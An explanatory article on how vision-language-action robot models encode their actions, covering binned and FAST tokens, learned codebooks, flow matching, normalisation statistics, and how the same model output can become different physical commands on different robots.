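# Opaque action interfaces in vision-language-action models

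## What does a vision-language-action model send to a robot?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and usually readings from the robot's joints, and outputs commands for the robot. Engineers start from a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. They hope that knowledge from the web carries over, so that an arm can pick out an object that appears in none of the robot recordings. RT-2, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was the first model called a VLA. Researchers have since applied the approach to two-armed robots, humanoids and drones.

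A vision-language-action model outputs a list of numbers, or symbols that software turns into numbers. Limits on what a robot may do near people are instead stated as speeds, forces, energies and distances. The action interface is the encoding, scaling, units and conventions that connect the model's output to the robot's controller. An interface is opaque to the extent that a person reading the output cannot tell how the robot will move.

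### From camera image to motor torque

Take one arm with a gripper, a camera above a table, and the instruction "put the cup on the plate". Sa, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, divide the typical model into three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors. A vision-language backbone processes those vectors together with the words of the instruction and the arm's joint positions. An action head then converts the backbone's internal state into a command. In symbols,

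a = f_act( f_VLM( f_vis(I), Tok(ℓ), q ) )

where I is the image, Tok(ℓ) the instruction after its division into word-pieces, q the joint positions and a the action. For an arm with n joints and a gripper, a has n + 1 numbers.

Most models for arms and hands output an action chunk, a short sequence of H future commands that the robot carries out before it queries the model again. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, call chunking standard in recent manipulation models, though most navigation models still predict one step at a time. Speed is a large part of the reason for chunking. π0, a 2024 model from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and needs 73 milliseconds to produce a chunk on a desktop graphics card, yet it controls robots at up to 50 commands a second, one every 20 milliseconds. It could not keep up if each pass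 produced only one action. Chunking also makes motion smoother, because the network generates neighbouring actions together. For two seven-joint arms with grippers, Sa and colleagues count 16 numbers per step, or 800 per 50-step chunk.

Software converts these numbers to physical units and passes the actions one after another to the controller, the conventional program that turns a commanded pose, velocity or joint position into motor torques. If the command is a gripper pose, the controller first solves for joint angles that reach it. A fast loop, which on many arms runs about a thousand times a second, then measures the joints and applies a torque that grows with the remaining error:

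τ = K_p (q* − q) − K_d q̇ + g(q)

Here q* is the target, q is the measured joint position, and q̇ is the joint velocity. K_p and K_d are gains that an engineer sets, and g(q) is the torque that holds the arm up against gravity. In this usual arrangement, the VLA model does not output a torque.

When a robot's controller acts like a spring between the gripper's actual and commanded positions, its stiffness matters most on contact. Suppose the commanded height is one centimetre below the table top. The gripper presses down with about 10 newtons if the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre, and about 30 newtons if it is 3,000. The model sends the same command in both cases, and its output does not include the stiffness.

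On humanoids, a second learned system runs beneath the vision-language-action model. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google DeepMind model small enough for a robot's own computer, on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The model output target joint angles for the arms and hands, but only a horizontal velocity and a heading for the lower body. A separate whole-body controller, trained with reinforcement learning, computed joint commands to follow those targets. Chen and colleagues warn that the same action chunk can lead to different physical outcomes, depending on how well the controller tracks it, delays, how far the joints give way, and contact with the surroundings.

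### What the classical pipeline leaves for an engineer to check

A classical robot program would move the cup in stages. A perception module estimates where the cup and the plate are. A task planner orders the steps: reach, grasp, lift, carry, release. A motion planner searches a geometric model of the scene for a collision-free path, and a trajectory generator assigns a time to each point on the path so that no joint exceeds its speed or acceleration limits. The controller then follows this trajectory. Each stage passes the next something with units, such as a position in metres or a speed profile, which an engineer can plot, log or reject. Most importantly, the program computes the whole path before any motor turns.

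A VLA model replaces everything above the controller with one network, or with two or three in a row. Sa and colleagues note that such a model does not explicitly optimise a trajectory; the trajectory emerges from successive chunks, each conditioned on the latest observation. When the arm starts to move towards the cup, the model has produced only the next chunk, perhaps a second of motion. The chunk after that will depend on an image the camera has not yet taken, so there is no complete path to test for collisions.

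However, a checkable path can still be unsafe. If the perception module gets a box's position wrong, a classical planner will route the arm around the wrong place. Classical methods also struggle with towels and other objects that lack a good geometric model, which is a large part of the case for learned policies. A policy is any rule, here usually a trained network, for choosing a robot's next action from its observations. Some VLA systems also restore an intermediate stage. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 outputs a subtask in words before its actions, and other systems predict a path across the camera image. Experiments are needed to determine whether the robot's motion then follows the words or the path.

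### Seven numbers and what they leave out

A common format for a single arm has seven numbers per action: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for the gripper itself. Here is an invented but typical example, converted to metres and radians.

| Quantity | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| change in x | 0.012 | 12 mm forward |
| change in y | −0.004 | 4 mm to the right |
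| change in z | −0.020 | 20 mm down |
| change in roll | 0.00 | no rotation |
| change in pitch | 0.03 | about 1.7 degrees |
| change in yaw | −0.01 | about 0.6 degrees |
| gripper | 1 | open |

That looks perfectly legible. It is legible, however, only to somebody who already knows several things that the seven numbers do not contain.

The coordinate system varies between models. The numbers above describe the end effector, the gripper or tool at the end of the arm. Other models command joint angles or joint velocities instead. A list of joint angles fixes the shape of the whole arm, but a human reader can't easily tell where the gripper will end up without a calculation. End-effector commands don't fix the shape of the whole arm. An arm with seven joints can hold its gripper in one pose with the elbow in many different places, and the controller chooses the elbow's position, which may matter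 more than the gripper's to a person standing beside the robot.

Commands can also be either delta or absolute. A delta command gives a change from a current or previous pose, while an absolute command gives the target itself. An engineer can compare an absolute position with a permitted region directly, but needs to know the starting point to check a delta. Software differs in which starting point it uses, and this affects how hard the robot pushes. Suppose the gripper is resting on the table and the model outputs ten commands of 2 millimetres downward. If the software adds each change to the previous target, the target sinks 20 millimetres into the table, and the spring from the earlier example, at 1,000 newtons per metre, pushes with 20 newtons. If the software adds each change to the measured pose, the target is never more than 2 millimetres below the gripper and the force stays near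 2 newtons.

The meaning of the gripper value is also a convention. A value of 1 means open on some robots and closed on others, and some grippers take a width or a continuous position instead of a binary open/close command.

Timing matters just as much, because the gripper's speed depends on how often commands are sent. The example row of numbers moves the gripper about 24 millimetres in a straight line, which works out to a gentle 0.12 metres per second at 5 commands a second but 1.2 metres per second at 50.

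The last variable is the number of steps in a chunk that the robot executes before the model receives a new image. Chen and colleagues had their humanoid finish each 1.6-second chunk before replanning. If someone reaches into the workspace 0.1 seconds after a chunk begins, the remaining 1.5 seconds of commands are still based on an image without a hand in it. Running fewer steps per chunk shortens this blind period but requires more computation and creates more joins between chunks. According to Kadam and Parsa, a robot that waits for each new chunk pauses at every join, while one that computes the next chunk during the current one can jerk when the two don't match. A method called real-time chunking fixes the actions that will run before the new chunk is ready and generates the rest to fit them. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk and each command lasts 20 milliseconds, so a new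 image cannot change roughly the next four commands. Some systems instead average overlapping chunks to reduce jitter, so the controller may receive a command that the model never output.

The models produce one of two kinds of output. Some emit action tokens, discrete symbols that the network generates the same way it generates words, each standing for part of a motion. Others emit continuous values directly, often from an action expert, a separate part of the model that generates motion from the language model's internal state. RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, use tokens, and both were slow. The 55-billion-parameter RT-2 ran at one to three steps a second on a cloud service, and the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA ran at about six on one graphics card. Continuous output has since become more common. Kadam and Parsa call one variety, flow matching, the current default in frontier systems,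 though some models still use discrete tokens.

### The systems of late 2026 and what their makers disclose

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model of that name on 10 November as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. The company gave its robotics partners access to the model. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid sorted metal brackets with a 96% success rate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that an "embodied reasoning" model kept track of the overall workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The same report notes that Google DeepMind did not give the task duration, number of trials or line speed.

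Google DeepMind's July 2026 documents for the preceding generation say little about the format of the actions. The product page, *Gemini Robotics*, describes a model that "converts vision and language input into motor control". The model card for the smaller version, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), describes the outputs only as "Robot actions as numerical values." Neither document gives a coordinate system, a unit, a command rate or a chunk length. The omission is partly excusable because customers who adapt the model choose part of the action format, which a general model card could hardly list. Chen and colleagues, for example, adapted the earlier On-Device model by sending Google their own recordings, each containing a set of observations, an instruction and an action chunk, and they chose the mix of joint angles and velocities in those recordings. The full description of such an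 interface exists only at the site where the robot works, and only if someone there has written it down.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, combines a four-billion-parameter language model with an 860-million-parameter action expert that generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company's earlier π0.5 has open weights, so outsiders can run it and study its outputs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and finds that they share a broad design, in which a vision-language backbone feeds a separate module that generates continuous action chunks.

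NVIDIA publishes GR00T's code and release notes, so its action format is more public than Google's, even though only the first version has a paper. Kadam and Parsa complain that nobody can check the data and evaluations of the later versions to the usual standard. GR00T N1 used absolute actions. N1.6 switched to chunks relative to the robot's current state, and N1.7 adopted relative end-effector actions, a format that works for both robot recordings and videos of human hands, presumably because a hand has a position and orientation that change but no robot joint angles. N1.7 also lengthened the chunk from 16 steps to 40 and widened the state and action vectors from 29 numbers to 132. An engineer who wrote a checking tool for N1 would have had to rewrite it for the later versions.

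Galaxea's G0.5 outputs actions as discrete tokens. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026) describes how the model writes a plan in words, then a token that names the arm to use, then the action tokens, all in one stream and with the same weights. Of these four systems, its output comes closest to a description of the robot's planned actions that a bystander could follow.

### Reading a command and limiting it

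Whether a person can tell what a model is about to command is a separate question from whether anything can keep that command within limits. A controller can scale down every motion that would exceed 0.25 metres per second, even if nobody understands how the network arrived at it. Conversely, an engineer may know every convention of the seven-number format and be able to read each row in a log, but at 50 rows a second no person can veto one before the arm moves.

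Google DeepMind advises enforcing safety largely outside the VLA model. Its model card recommends low-level controllers for collision-free motion planning, balance and force control, along with hardware-specific safety mechanisms, and it assigns judgements about the meaning of a task to a separate reasoning model. The company also designed its models to stop work when they detect a person entering the operating area, but *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes that feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A speed cap in the controller can be far more dependable, but it doesn't show whether the arm is moving toward a cup or the hand beside it.

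## How are motions encoded, and what can a person read from the code?

To check a command before the arm moves, a person has to convert the model's output back into numbers like the seven in the example row. Some encodings require only one line of arithmetic for this, while others require a second neural network, without which the output is a list of arbitrary symbols.

### One bin per coordinate

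The easiest encoding to read is also the oldest in VLA models. Engineers divide the range of each coordinate into 256 equal bins, and the model outputs one bin number for every coordinate at every time step. RT-2 and OpenVLA both work this way, as did RT-1, the Google model that preceded RT-2. On a scale from −1 to 1 each bin is 2/256 wide, about 0.0078, so bin b, counting from zero, has its centre at

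a = −1 + (b + 0.5) × 2/256

Bin 204 therefore decodes to 0.598. The distance and direction the arm moves at that value depend on statistics from the training data, but the conversion from bin to value is not hidden. Neighbouring bins stand for similar motions, so bin 205 decodes to 0.605. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) scores OpenVLA's predictions in a way that works only because the bin numbers are ordered and not arbitrary labels. Besides counting exact matches, it counts a prediction as correct if it lands within five bins of the recorded action, which is about 2% of the range.

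The rest of a token's meaning comes from its position in the sequence. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) uses one token per time step for each of the seven numbers in the example row, so the sixteenth token in a chunk is always the sideways (y) translation at the third step. A reader has to know this layout to interpret the tokens. *RT-2* (2023) defines a string of eight fields, beginning with a flag that ends the task, but the possible output it gives, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", has only seven numbers, and a reader can't tell from the string which field is missing.

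The bin numbers may not appear as numbers in a log. One version of RT-2 has a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so its output prints as digits. The other version overwrites the 256 tokens that its language model used least. *OpenVLA* (2024) does the same with the last 256 entries in the vocabulary of Llama 2, its language model. If an engineer prints the output with the ordinary Llama vocabulary, the log shows rare fragments of text, which software must map back to bins.

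OpenVLA sets the ends of its scale at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, whereas RT-2 used the minimum and maximum. Using percentiles prevents a single outlier from stretching the range and widening every bin, but the model then cannot reproduce the most extreme recorded commands.

Binning became less common because it produces too many tokens that are too similar to each other. A two-armed robot with 14 coordinates in total, commanded 50 times a second, needs 700 tokens for one second of motion. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, showed why models learn badly from such sequences. They trained a small network to draw a smooth curve through four given points, and varied only how finely they sampled the curve, from 25 values to 800. With binned values, the error rose steeply with finer sampling, until the network just repeated the first value. Consecutive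 values on a finely sampled curve are almost equal, so copying the last token is nearly always a good guess, and the network learns little else. On real robots, policies with binned actions made no progress at clearing a table at 20 commands a second or folding T-shirts at 50. The same encoding had worked for OpenVLA on slower recordings, such as the BridgeV2 dataset, which has 5 commands a second.

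### FAST and the loss of a fixed axis and time

Pertsch and colleagues' alternative, also called FAST, compresses the whole chunk before the model sees it. The method first scales each coordinate so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data fall at −1 and 1. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses, to each coordinate separately:

C_k,d = Σ_t A_t,d · cos( (π/H) · (t + ½) · k ), with t running from 0 to H − 1

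Here A_t,d is the value of coordinate d at step t, H is the number of steps and k is the frequency. The coefficient for k = 0 is the sum of the coordinate's values over all steps, so it determines the average. Coefficients with low k describe the broad shape of the motion, and those with high k describe quick changes. The software multiplies the coefficients by 10, rounds them to whole numbers, and writes them in one row, starting with the lowest frequency of every coordinate. Byte-pair encoding, a compression method that language models use for text, then replaces frequent runs of numbers with single tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024.

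An invented chunk with four steps and two coordinates shows what happens to the meaning.

| Coordinate | Scaled values at steps 1 to 4 | Coefficients after scaling and rounding |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 20, −6, 0, 0 |
| z | −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | −12, 0, 0, 0 |

The row of numbers is 20, −12, −6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Running the transform backwards gives x values of 0.22, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.78, close to the originals. Changing the 20 to 24 raises every x value in the chunk by 0.1, to 0.32, 0.49, 0.71 and 0.88. In a binned code, changing one number alters only one coordinate at one moment.

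Byte-pair encoding removes the remaining order by merging numbers that often occur together. Suppose 20 and −12 become one token. That token sets the average of x and the average of z over all four steps, so it doesn't correspond to a single axis or time. Suppose another token stands for the pair −6, 0. If the earlier tokens expand to two numbers, the −6 is third in the row and changes how x varies over the four steps, while z is unaffected. If they expand to three, the −6 applies to z instead. A reader therefore can't look up a FAST token in a fixed table of movements, because its effect depends on how many numbers the earlier tokens expand to.

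Although a person cannot read a FAST sequence, software that has the tokenizer can turn a finished one into a table of scaled values before the robot moves, because every step of FAST can be reversed quickly. An investigator with a log of token numbers needs the same tokenizer, since its byte-pair vocabulary depends on the dataset used to train it. Pertsch and colleagues reduced this problem by releasing a general version trained on about a million chunks from many robots.

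Some token sequences cannot be decoded into a motion. The reverse transform in the example needs exactly eight numbers, but a model can output tokens that expand to seven or nine. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning*, point out that software must either restrict the model's choice of tokens in advance or pad, cut or reject the invalid sequence. Padding and cutting matter most for anyone reading the log, because the robot may carry out a motion that the recorded tokens do not define.

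FAST encoded a second of shirt-folding in 53 tokens, compared with 700 for binning, and policies trained with FAST learned tasks at which binning had failed. The saving was much smaller on BridgeV2, which uses only 5 commands a second: FAST reduced the count from 35 tokens to 20.

### Codes that need a second network

Engineers can also train a neural network to produce the code. An encoder compresses an action chunk into a few vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a numbered list, the codebook. The entry's number becomes the token. A decoder network, trained together with the encoder, turns the entries back into motion. Entries 17 and 18 may stand for very different movements, and no formula relates them. *BiCAT* (2026) names nine learned tokenizers, six of them from 2026, so knowing how to decode one helps little with the others.

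*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir et al., 2026) measured how well action tokens reveal the verb in the robot's instruction, such as "push", "fold" or "flip", using 27,271 BridgeV2 recordings with 17 verbs. The original trajectories carried about 1.26 bits of information about the verb. Binned, FAST and codebook tokens all carried less, and the loss generally grew with compression. Training had rewarded the tokenizers for keeping numerical errors small, but even a small error can blur the difference between two verbs.

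Li and colleagues then added a second training objective for the codebook of their tokenizer, SALT, which was that a fixed language model should be able to reconstruct the written instruction from the codes. Some entries became selective for one verb. Of the chunks that used one entry, 98% came from recordings whose verb was "flip", and for another entry, 74% came from recordings whose verb was "turn". The "turn" entry also covered recordings with the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes the same movement without the word. An ordinary codebook and FAST had selective tokens only for the most common verbs.

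This is the best evidence so far that a learned code can have readable parts, but the vocabulary as a whole improved much less than those two entries. With every verb weighted equally, a classifier scored 39.1 from SALT's tokens, 37.3 from the ordinary codebook's and 53.0 from the original trajectories. Even from the "flip" entry, a reader can infer only what kind of task the chunk probably belongs to, not where the gripper will go. SALT also raised a small, half-billion-parameter model's success rate on four simulated tasks from 42.7% to 71.9%, but Li and colleagues do not establish whether the more readable codes caused the gain.

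Liu and colleagues ordered the tokens by importance instead. They hid later tokens at random during training and trained the decoder to rebuild the whole chunk from the rest, so the first token came to hold a rough version of the complete motion and the later ones refined it. Every sequence decodes to some motion, which avoids FAST's invalid outputs. In principle, a supervisor could decode the first token to preview the chunk while the model generated the rest, though the preview would be crude. When the real robot acted on one token alone, it stacked cups in 3 of 20 attempts, compared with 16 of 20 with all eight tokens.

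*ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) is a tokenizer that restores some of the physical order that binning preserves by construction. Average error can hide a reversal in that order. Suppose the gripper stops at 10 millimetres in one demonstration and 12 in another, because the second cup stood 2 millimetres further away. If the decoder returns 11.5 and 10.5, both errors are only 1.5 millimetres, but the robot now reaches further for the nearer cup. This can happen even when the policy predicts every token correctly, because the robot executes the decoded motion.

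To keep physically similar motions close together in the code, Lian and colleagues define a distance between chunks based on differences in position, rotation and gripper state. For each chunk in a training batch, they pick a physically near chunk and a far one, and penalise the tokenizer if the near one's code is not closer than the far one's. They then rank each chunk's 32 nearest neighbours by distance, before and after encoding. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.902 to 0.953, where 1 means the order is unchanged. Success on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, rose from 90.9% to 94.8%, and on a version with altered cameras, lighting and layouts it rose from 60.4% to 68.8%. However, the order is in the distances between the vectors behind the codes. The numbers in the log are still arbitrary labels, 16 for every eight steps, so a person still needs the decoder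 to read them.

Latent actions are further from commands, because their codes come from images and describe changes in the scene rather than joint movements. In the variant that *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) calls explicit direct decoding, the language model predicts these codes as tokens, and a separate action head converts the result into motion. That head also takes in the current image and the robot's state, so the same code can produce different movements in different scenes. Even someone with all the network weights could not determine the motion from a code alone.

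Other systems drop the numbered list and keep the compressed vectors. *ViDAL* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and decoder for action chunks with an additional task, in which another network predicts a compressed form of the upcoming video from the current image and the action vector. The policy later outputs such vectors, and the decoder turns them into commands. On a benchmark of 50 simulated two-arm tasks, this raised the success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 from 54.3% to 65.5%. On two real robots, the success rate rose by 20.0 and 23.4 percentage points, although with only ten attempts per task.

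By one measure, ViDAL's vectors are harder to summarise than the raw action chunks they replace. Accounting for 95% of the variation took 40 independent directions for the vectors, compared with 14 for the action chunks. However, Xu and colleagues could decode the vectors into video frames that a person can inspect. In their examples, these frames resembled the real future, including the gripper's position and the moments of contact. Another network predicts the frames, so they can be wrong when the motion is right, or right when the motion is wrong. The robot runs without the video, which Xu and colleagues use only for analysis.

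Even the task can be hard to identify from a compressed vector. In *PAIR* (2026), a simple classifier identified the task with 35.2% accuracy from vectors trained only to reproduce actions, and with 87.8% accuracy from vectors built to connect the task's meaning to the action.

### Flow matching and the starting noise

Flow matching has no vocabulary at all. The action expert begins with a table of random numbers, one row for each time step and one column for each coordinate, and alters the whole table in small steps until it is a plausible action chunk. During training, software mixes a recorded chunk a with random noise ξ in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

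x_τ = τ a + (1 − τ) ξ

The network v sees the mixture, the value of τ, and the context c of images and instruction. It learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded chunk by minimising

‖ v(x_τ, c, τ) − (a − ξ) ‖²

When the robot is running, there is no recorded chunk, so the software starts from noise at τ = 0 and repeatedly shifts the table's values a short way in the predicted direction. π0, which *Physical AI* (2026) treats as the reference design, takes ten such steps.

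The result depends on the starting noise. Suppose an action chunk contains one number, and people in the training data steered around an obstacle equally often on the left (+1) and on the right (−1). A well-trained flow model that starts from 0.3 ends near +1, and one that starts from −0.3 ends near −1, even though the image, instruction and network are identical. An investigator who wants to reproduce a movement therefore needs the starting noise, or the random seed that generated it, as well as the camera images. Engineers can make the model repeatable by fixing the noise, but the choice of side is still arbitrary.

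*Physical AI* describes a simpler design, for a later version of OpenVLA, that outputs the numbers directly, without random noise. Its training minimises the average absolute error. In the obstacle example, every value from −1 to 1 has the same average error, so training penalises steering straight into the obstacle no more than steering around it. The randomness helps avoid this problem.

A finished chunk from a flow model is in one respect easier to read than FAST tokens, because it is already a table of scaled values, each with a fixed axis and time, like a decoded binned chunk. Before the last step, the tables are still partly noise, so a reader can't get anything meaningful from them. Flow models also don't produce token probabilities, which engineers might use as a warning signal. If the action expert generates ViDAL's vectors instead of commands, even the finished table is unreadable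 without the decoder.

Many recent systems use both tokens and flow matching, which can mislead someone looking for a readable code. In what Liu and colleagues call token co-training, the language model learns to predict action tokens, and this shapes its internal state. When the robot is running, a flow-matching expert generates the motion, and those predictions are not used. If an engineer printed the tokens, they would show a separate prediction of the action, not the command sent to the controller.

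Flow matching generates actions faster than token prediction. Pertsch and colleagues measured about 100 milliseconds for π0 to generate a one-second chunk of motion, and about 750 for π0-FAST, the same model with FAST tokens. π0-FAST is slower because it runs its full language model once for each of 30 to 60 tokens. But it trained with a fifth of the computing time, and in tests on unfamiliar tables it followed instructions more closely than π0, which often ignored them.

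### Steering an arm by inserting tokens

If FAST tokens carry meaning, replacing a few of them should change the motion in a predictable way. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) tested this with π0-FAST on a real seven-joint arm, without retraining. A person chooses a direction. Software converts it to a gripper velocity and then to joint velocities, extends these over the ten steps of a chunk, and encodes the result with FAST. The software inserts only the first few of these tokens, and the model generates the rest of the sequence, continuing from them.

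Chan and Kao placed four blocks around a bowl and gave the instruction "pick up the block and place it in the bowl", which did not specify which block. They counted how often the arm took the block in the intended direction. Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the gripper travelled.

| Tokens inserted | Share of runs in the intended direction | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
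| 1 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

One token did little better than the 0.25 expected from choosing among four blocks at random. Two were enough, but with more, the arm tended to overshoot because the model had fewer tokens left to adapt the motion to the scene.

The position of the inserted tokens also mattered. Chan and Kao inserted two tokens again, but later in the sequence, towards the higher frequencies. The arm still picked up a block and put it in the bowl, but it chose the intended block less often. They conclude that low-frequency tokens steer the motion more strongly, which fits the mathematics of FAST. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of position, because FAST always puts low frequencies first and an early token influences every token generated after it. The steering command was also a constant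 velocity. If it stayed the same throughout the chunk, the transform would put all of it into the k = 0 coefficients, so the later tokens would contain mostly zeros and little information about direction.

Inserted tokens could also correct the model's choice of object. When the instruction named the green cube or the blue rectangular block, π0-FAST picked up the wrong object every time. With steering, it succeeded every time, and the person supplied fewer than a quarter of the movement's tokens.

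Chan and Kao describe action tokens as "controllable semantic interfaces", but their results support "controllable" better than "semantic". In one test, they inserted the same two tokens in 20 different arrangements of blocks, and the model continued with varied sequences. The pair pushed the arm in a direction but did not determine its exact movement, so a person who found the pair in a log could not infer what the arm had done. The experiments also started from a known direction and worked toward tokens. Reading a command requires working from tokens to a movement, which they did not attempt.

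Seven people then used the method on two household tasks, pressing keys for six directions while the software inserted four tokens at a time. In one task, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. Success rose from 10.0% without steering to 72.5% with it, and the median time fell from 74 seconds to 42. In the other, the robot had to swap two sponges between plates, using a third plate to hold one temporarily. The score, which gives a third of a point for each correct move of a sponge, rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. The unaided robot never completed the swap because π0-FAST has no memory of earlier moves, whereas the people steering it could remember them.

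Chan and Kao report that the drawer closed gently even though each key press stood for a fixed speed of half a metre per second. They attribute this to the tokens that the model added after the inserted ones, and suggest that using the same keys without the model would probably have slammed the drawer. They did not test this, since they compared steering only with the unaided robot.

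## Why can the same model output become a different physical command?

A model's decoded tokens and a flow-matching expert's output table both contain scaled values without units. To turn a value such as 0.6 into a movement, software needs statistics from a training dataset and the conventions of the robot's controller. Neither is part of the network's weights, so two robots can run identical weights, produce identical outputs and move differently.

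### From a scaled value to millimetres

Metres, radians and gripper widths have very different ranges, so engineers rescale them before training, often with the 1st and 99th percentiles that OpenVLA and FAST use, written q01 and q99 here. Unnormalisation reverses the rescaling while the robot is running. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, use a scale from −1 to 1, on which a model output z becomes

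a = q01 + (z + 1)/2 × (q99 − q01)

Other papers use a scale from 0 to 1, which gives

a = q01 + z × (q99 − q01)

Suppose the model outputs 0.6 for forward movement on the −1 to 1 scale. If the dataset's range is −20 to 20 millimetres, the command is 12 millimetres. If the range is −50 to 50, it is 30 millimetres. Software that wrongly assumes the 0 to 1 scale would get 4 and 10 millimetres.

A scaled value of zero does not always mean "stay still" either. In *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for robot memory, the gripper's range runs from −10 to 40 millimetres, so an output of zero sets the target to the midpoint, 15 millimetres, and opens the fingers part-way. To keep the gripper still, a policy has to output the gripper's current width.

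Physical Intelligence stores normalisation statistics with the model's weights, and the user picks a set by robot name. *Normalization statistics*, a page of documentation for π0, lists nine sets, including two for arms made by Franka. The "franka" set is for joint angles sent 20 times a second, and the "droid" set is for joint velocities sent 15 times a second. If the first value is 0.5 after unnormalisation, the first joint moves to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) under the "franka" convention. Under the "droid" convention, it turns at 0.5 radians per second, or about 2 degrees before the next command. Statistics can also go missing when people convert a model for other software. In a Hugging Face discussion, *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a developer trying to deploy a converted copy of π0.5 could not find them among the released files.

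On LIBERO, the simulator's controller scales unnormalised values a second time to get physical movements of at most 0.05 metres or 0.5 radians per coordinate per command (*PhaseLoRA*, 2026). An unnormalised 0.6 therefore means 30 millimetres of translation or about 17 degrees of rotation. These maxima are settings that vary even between tasks in one simulator. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a value of 1 means 0.05 metres in two tasks but 0.40 metres of horizontal motion in a third, where the robot wipes a table.

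Before this second scaling, the controller clips each coordinate separately to the range −1 to 1, which can change a movement's direction as well as its size. For example, without clipping, a command of 1.5 forward and 0.5 sideways would move the gripper 75 millimetres forward and 25 sideways, about 18 degrees off straight ahead. Clipping cuts the forward movement to 50 millimetres, which increases the angle to about 27 degrees. *FreeSpeed* (2026), which speeds up and slows down trained policies, found that 59.7% of commands exceeded the bounds in one double-speed condition, and widened the controller's range to avoid the distortion.

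### Selecting the wrong statistics

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, argues that a safety review can approve a network's weights and still miss the policy that the robot executes. Tai defines an executable policy as a list of five parts:

(f, I, Z, U_k, C)

Here f is the trained network, I is the software that prepares images and instructions, and Z is the format of the scaled action. U_k is the unnormaliser, where the key k names the set of statistics it uses. C is the controller's conventions, such as the meaning of the gripper value and the control rate. The robot receives the command C(U_k(z)). Two deployments are equivalent only if they issue the same physical actions, with the same probabilities, after every possible history of observations, which identical weights do not guarantee.

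When software selects the wrong statistics, the error in each coordinate follows from arithmetic. With z on the 0 to 1 scale, c for the correct statistics and w for the wrong ones, it is

Δ = (q01ʷ − q01ᶜ) + z × [(q99ʷ − q01ʷ) − (q99ᶜ − q01ᶜ)]

In the forward-movement example, 0.6 on the −1 to 1 scale is 0.8 on the 0 to 1 scale. The error is −30 + 0.8 × 60 = 18 millimetres, the difference between 12 and 30. Both ranges are centred on zero, so a command to stay still is unaffected and larger movements have larger errors. If the wrong range were 0 to 40 millimetres, every command would be 20 millimetres too far forward, including a command to stay still.

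The formula does not contain the network, so an engineer can check for this error without running a model or moving a robot. Tai's check, ExecSpec, scales a sample of recorded actions with the intended statistics, then converts them back twice, once with the intended statistics and once with the candidate statistics. It reports the distance between the two results, which Tai calls drift, and the coordinates that contribute most to it. It also reports whether both sets of statistics rescale the same coordinates, since many sets don't rescale the gripper value.

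### Demonstrations replayed with the wrong statistics

To find out whether such errors matter, Tai replayed recorded LIBERO demonstrations in simulation. Each replay used the recorded starting state and the same scaled actions, and only the statistics changed. The substitute statistics came from another LIBERO suite or a mixture of suites, which someone might copy by mistake. Tai kept only demonstrations that succeeded with the correct statistics, which left 28 of 30 for LIBERO-Goal and 26 of 30 for LIBERO-Spatial. Tai also tested smaller errors by moving the percentiles 25%, 50% and 75% of the way to the wrong values.

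| Suite | Wrong statistics | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Long | 28/28 | 17/28 | 7/28 | 0/28 | 2/28 |
| Goal | Spatial | 28/28 | 22/28 | 18/28 | 13/28 | 8/28 |
| Goal | mixture | 28/28 | 20/28 | 15/28 | 9/28 | 5/28 |
| Spatial | Long | 26/26 | 9/26 | 1/26 | 0/26 | 0/26 |
| Spatial | Goal | 26/26 | 20/26 | 14/26 | 7/26 | 4/26 |
| Spatial | mixture | 26/26 | 14/26 | 7/26 | 4/26 | 3/26 |

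On LIBERO-Object, all four substitutes reduced success from 28/28 to 0/28. On LIBERO-Long, two reduced it from 23/23 to 0/23, and the third reduced it to 1/23. The gripper values were the same under every substitute, so the failures cannot have come from a reversed sign opening the gripper at the wrong time.

For LIBERO-Goal with the Long suite's statistics, the average drift was 0.199 in the controller's input units. At LIBERO's default scaling, the vertical part of the drift averages 5.5 millimetres per command, and the largest rotational part is about 3 degrees. Errors in the same direction add up over the many commands in an episode, even though a single error of that size might not matter.

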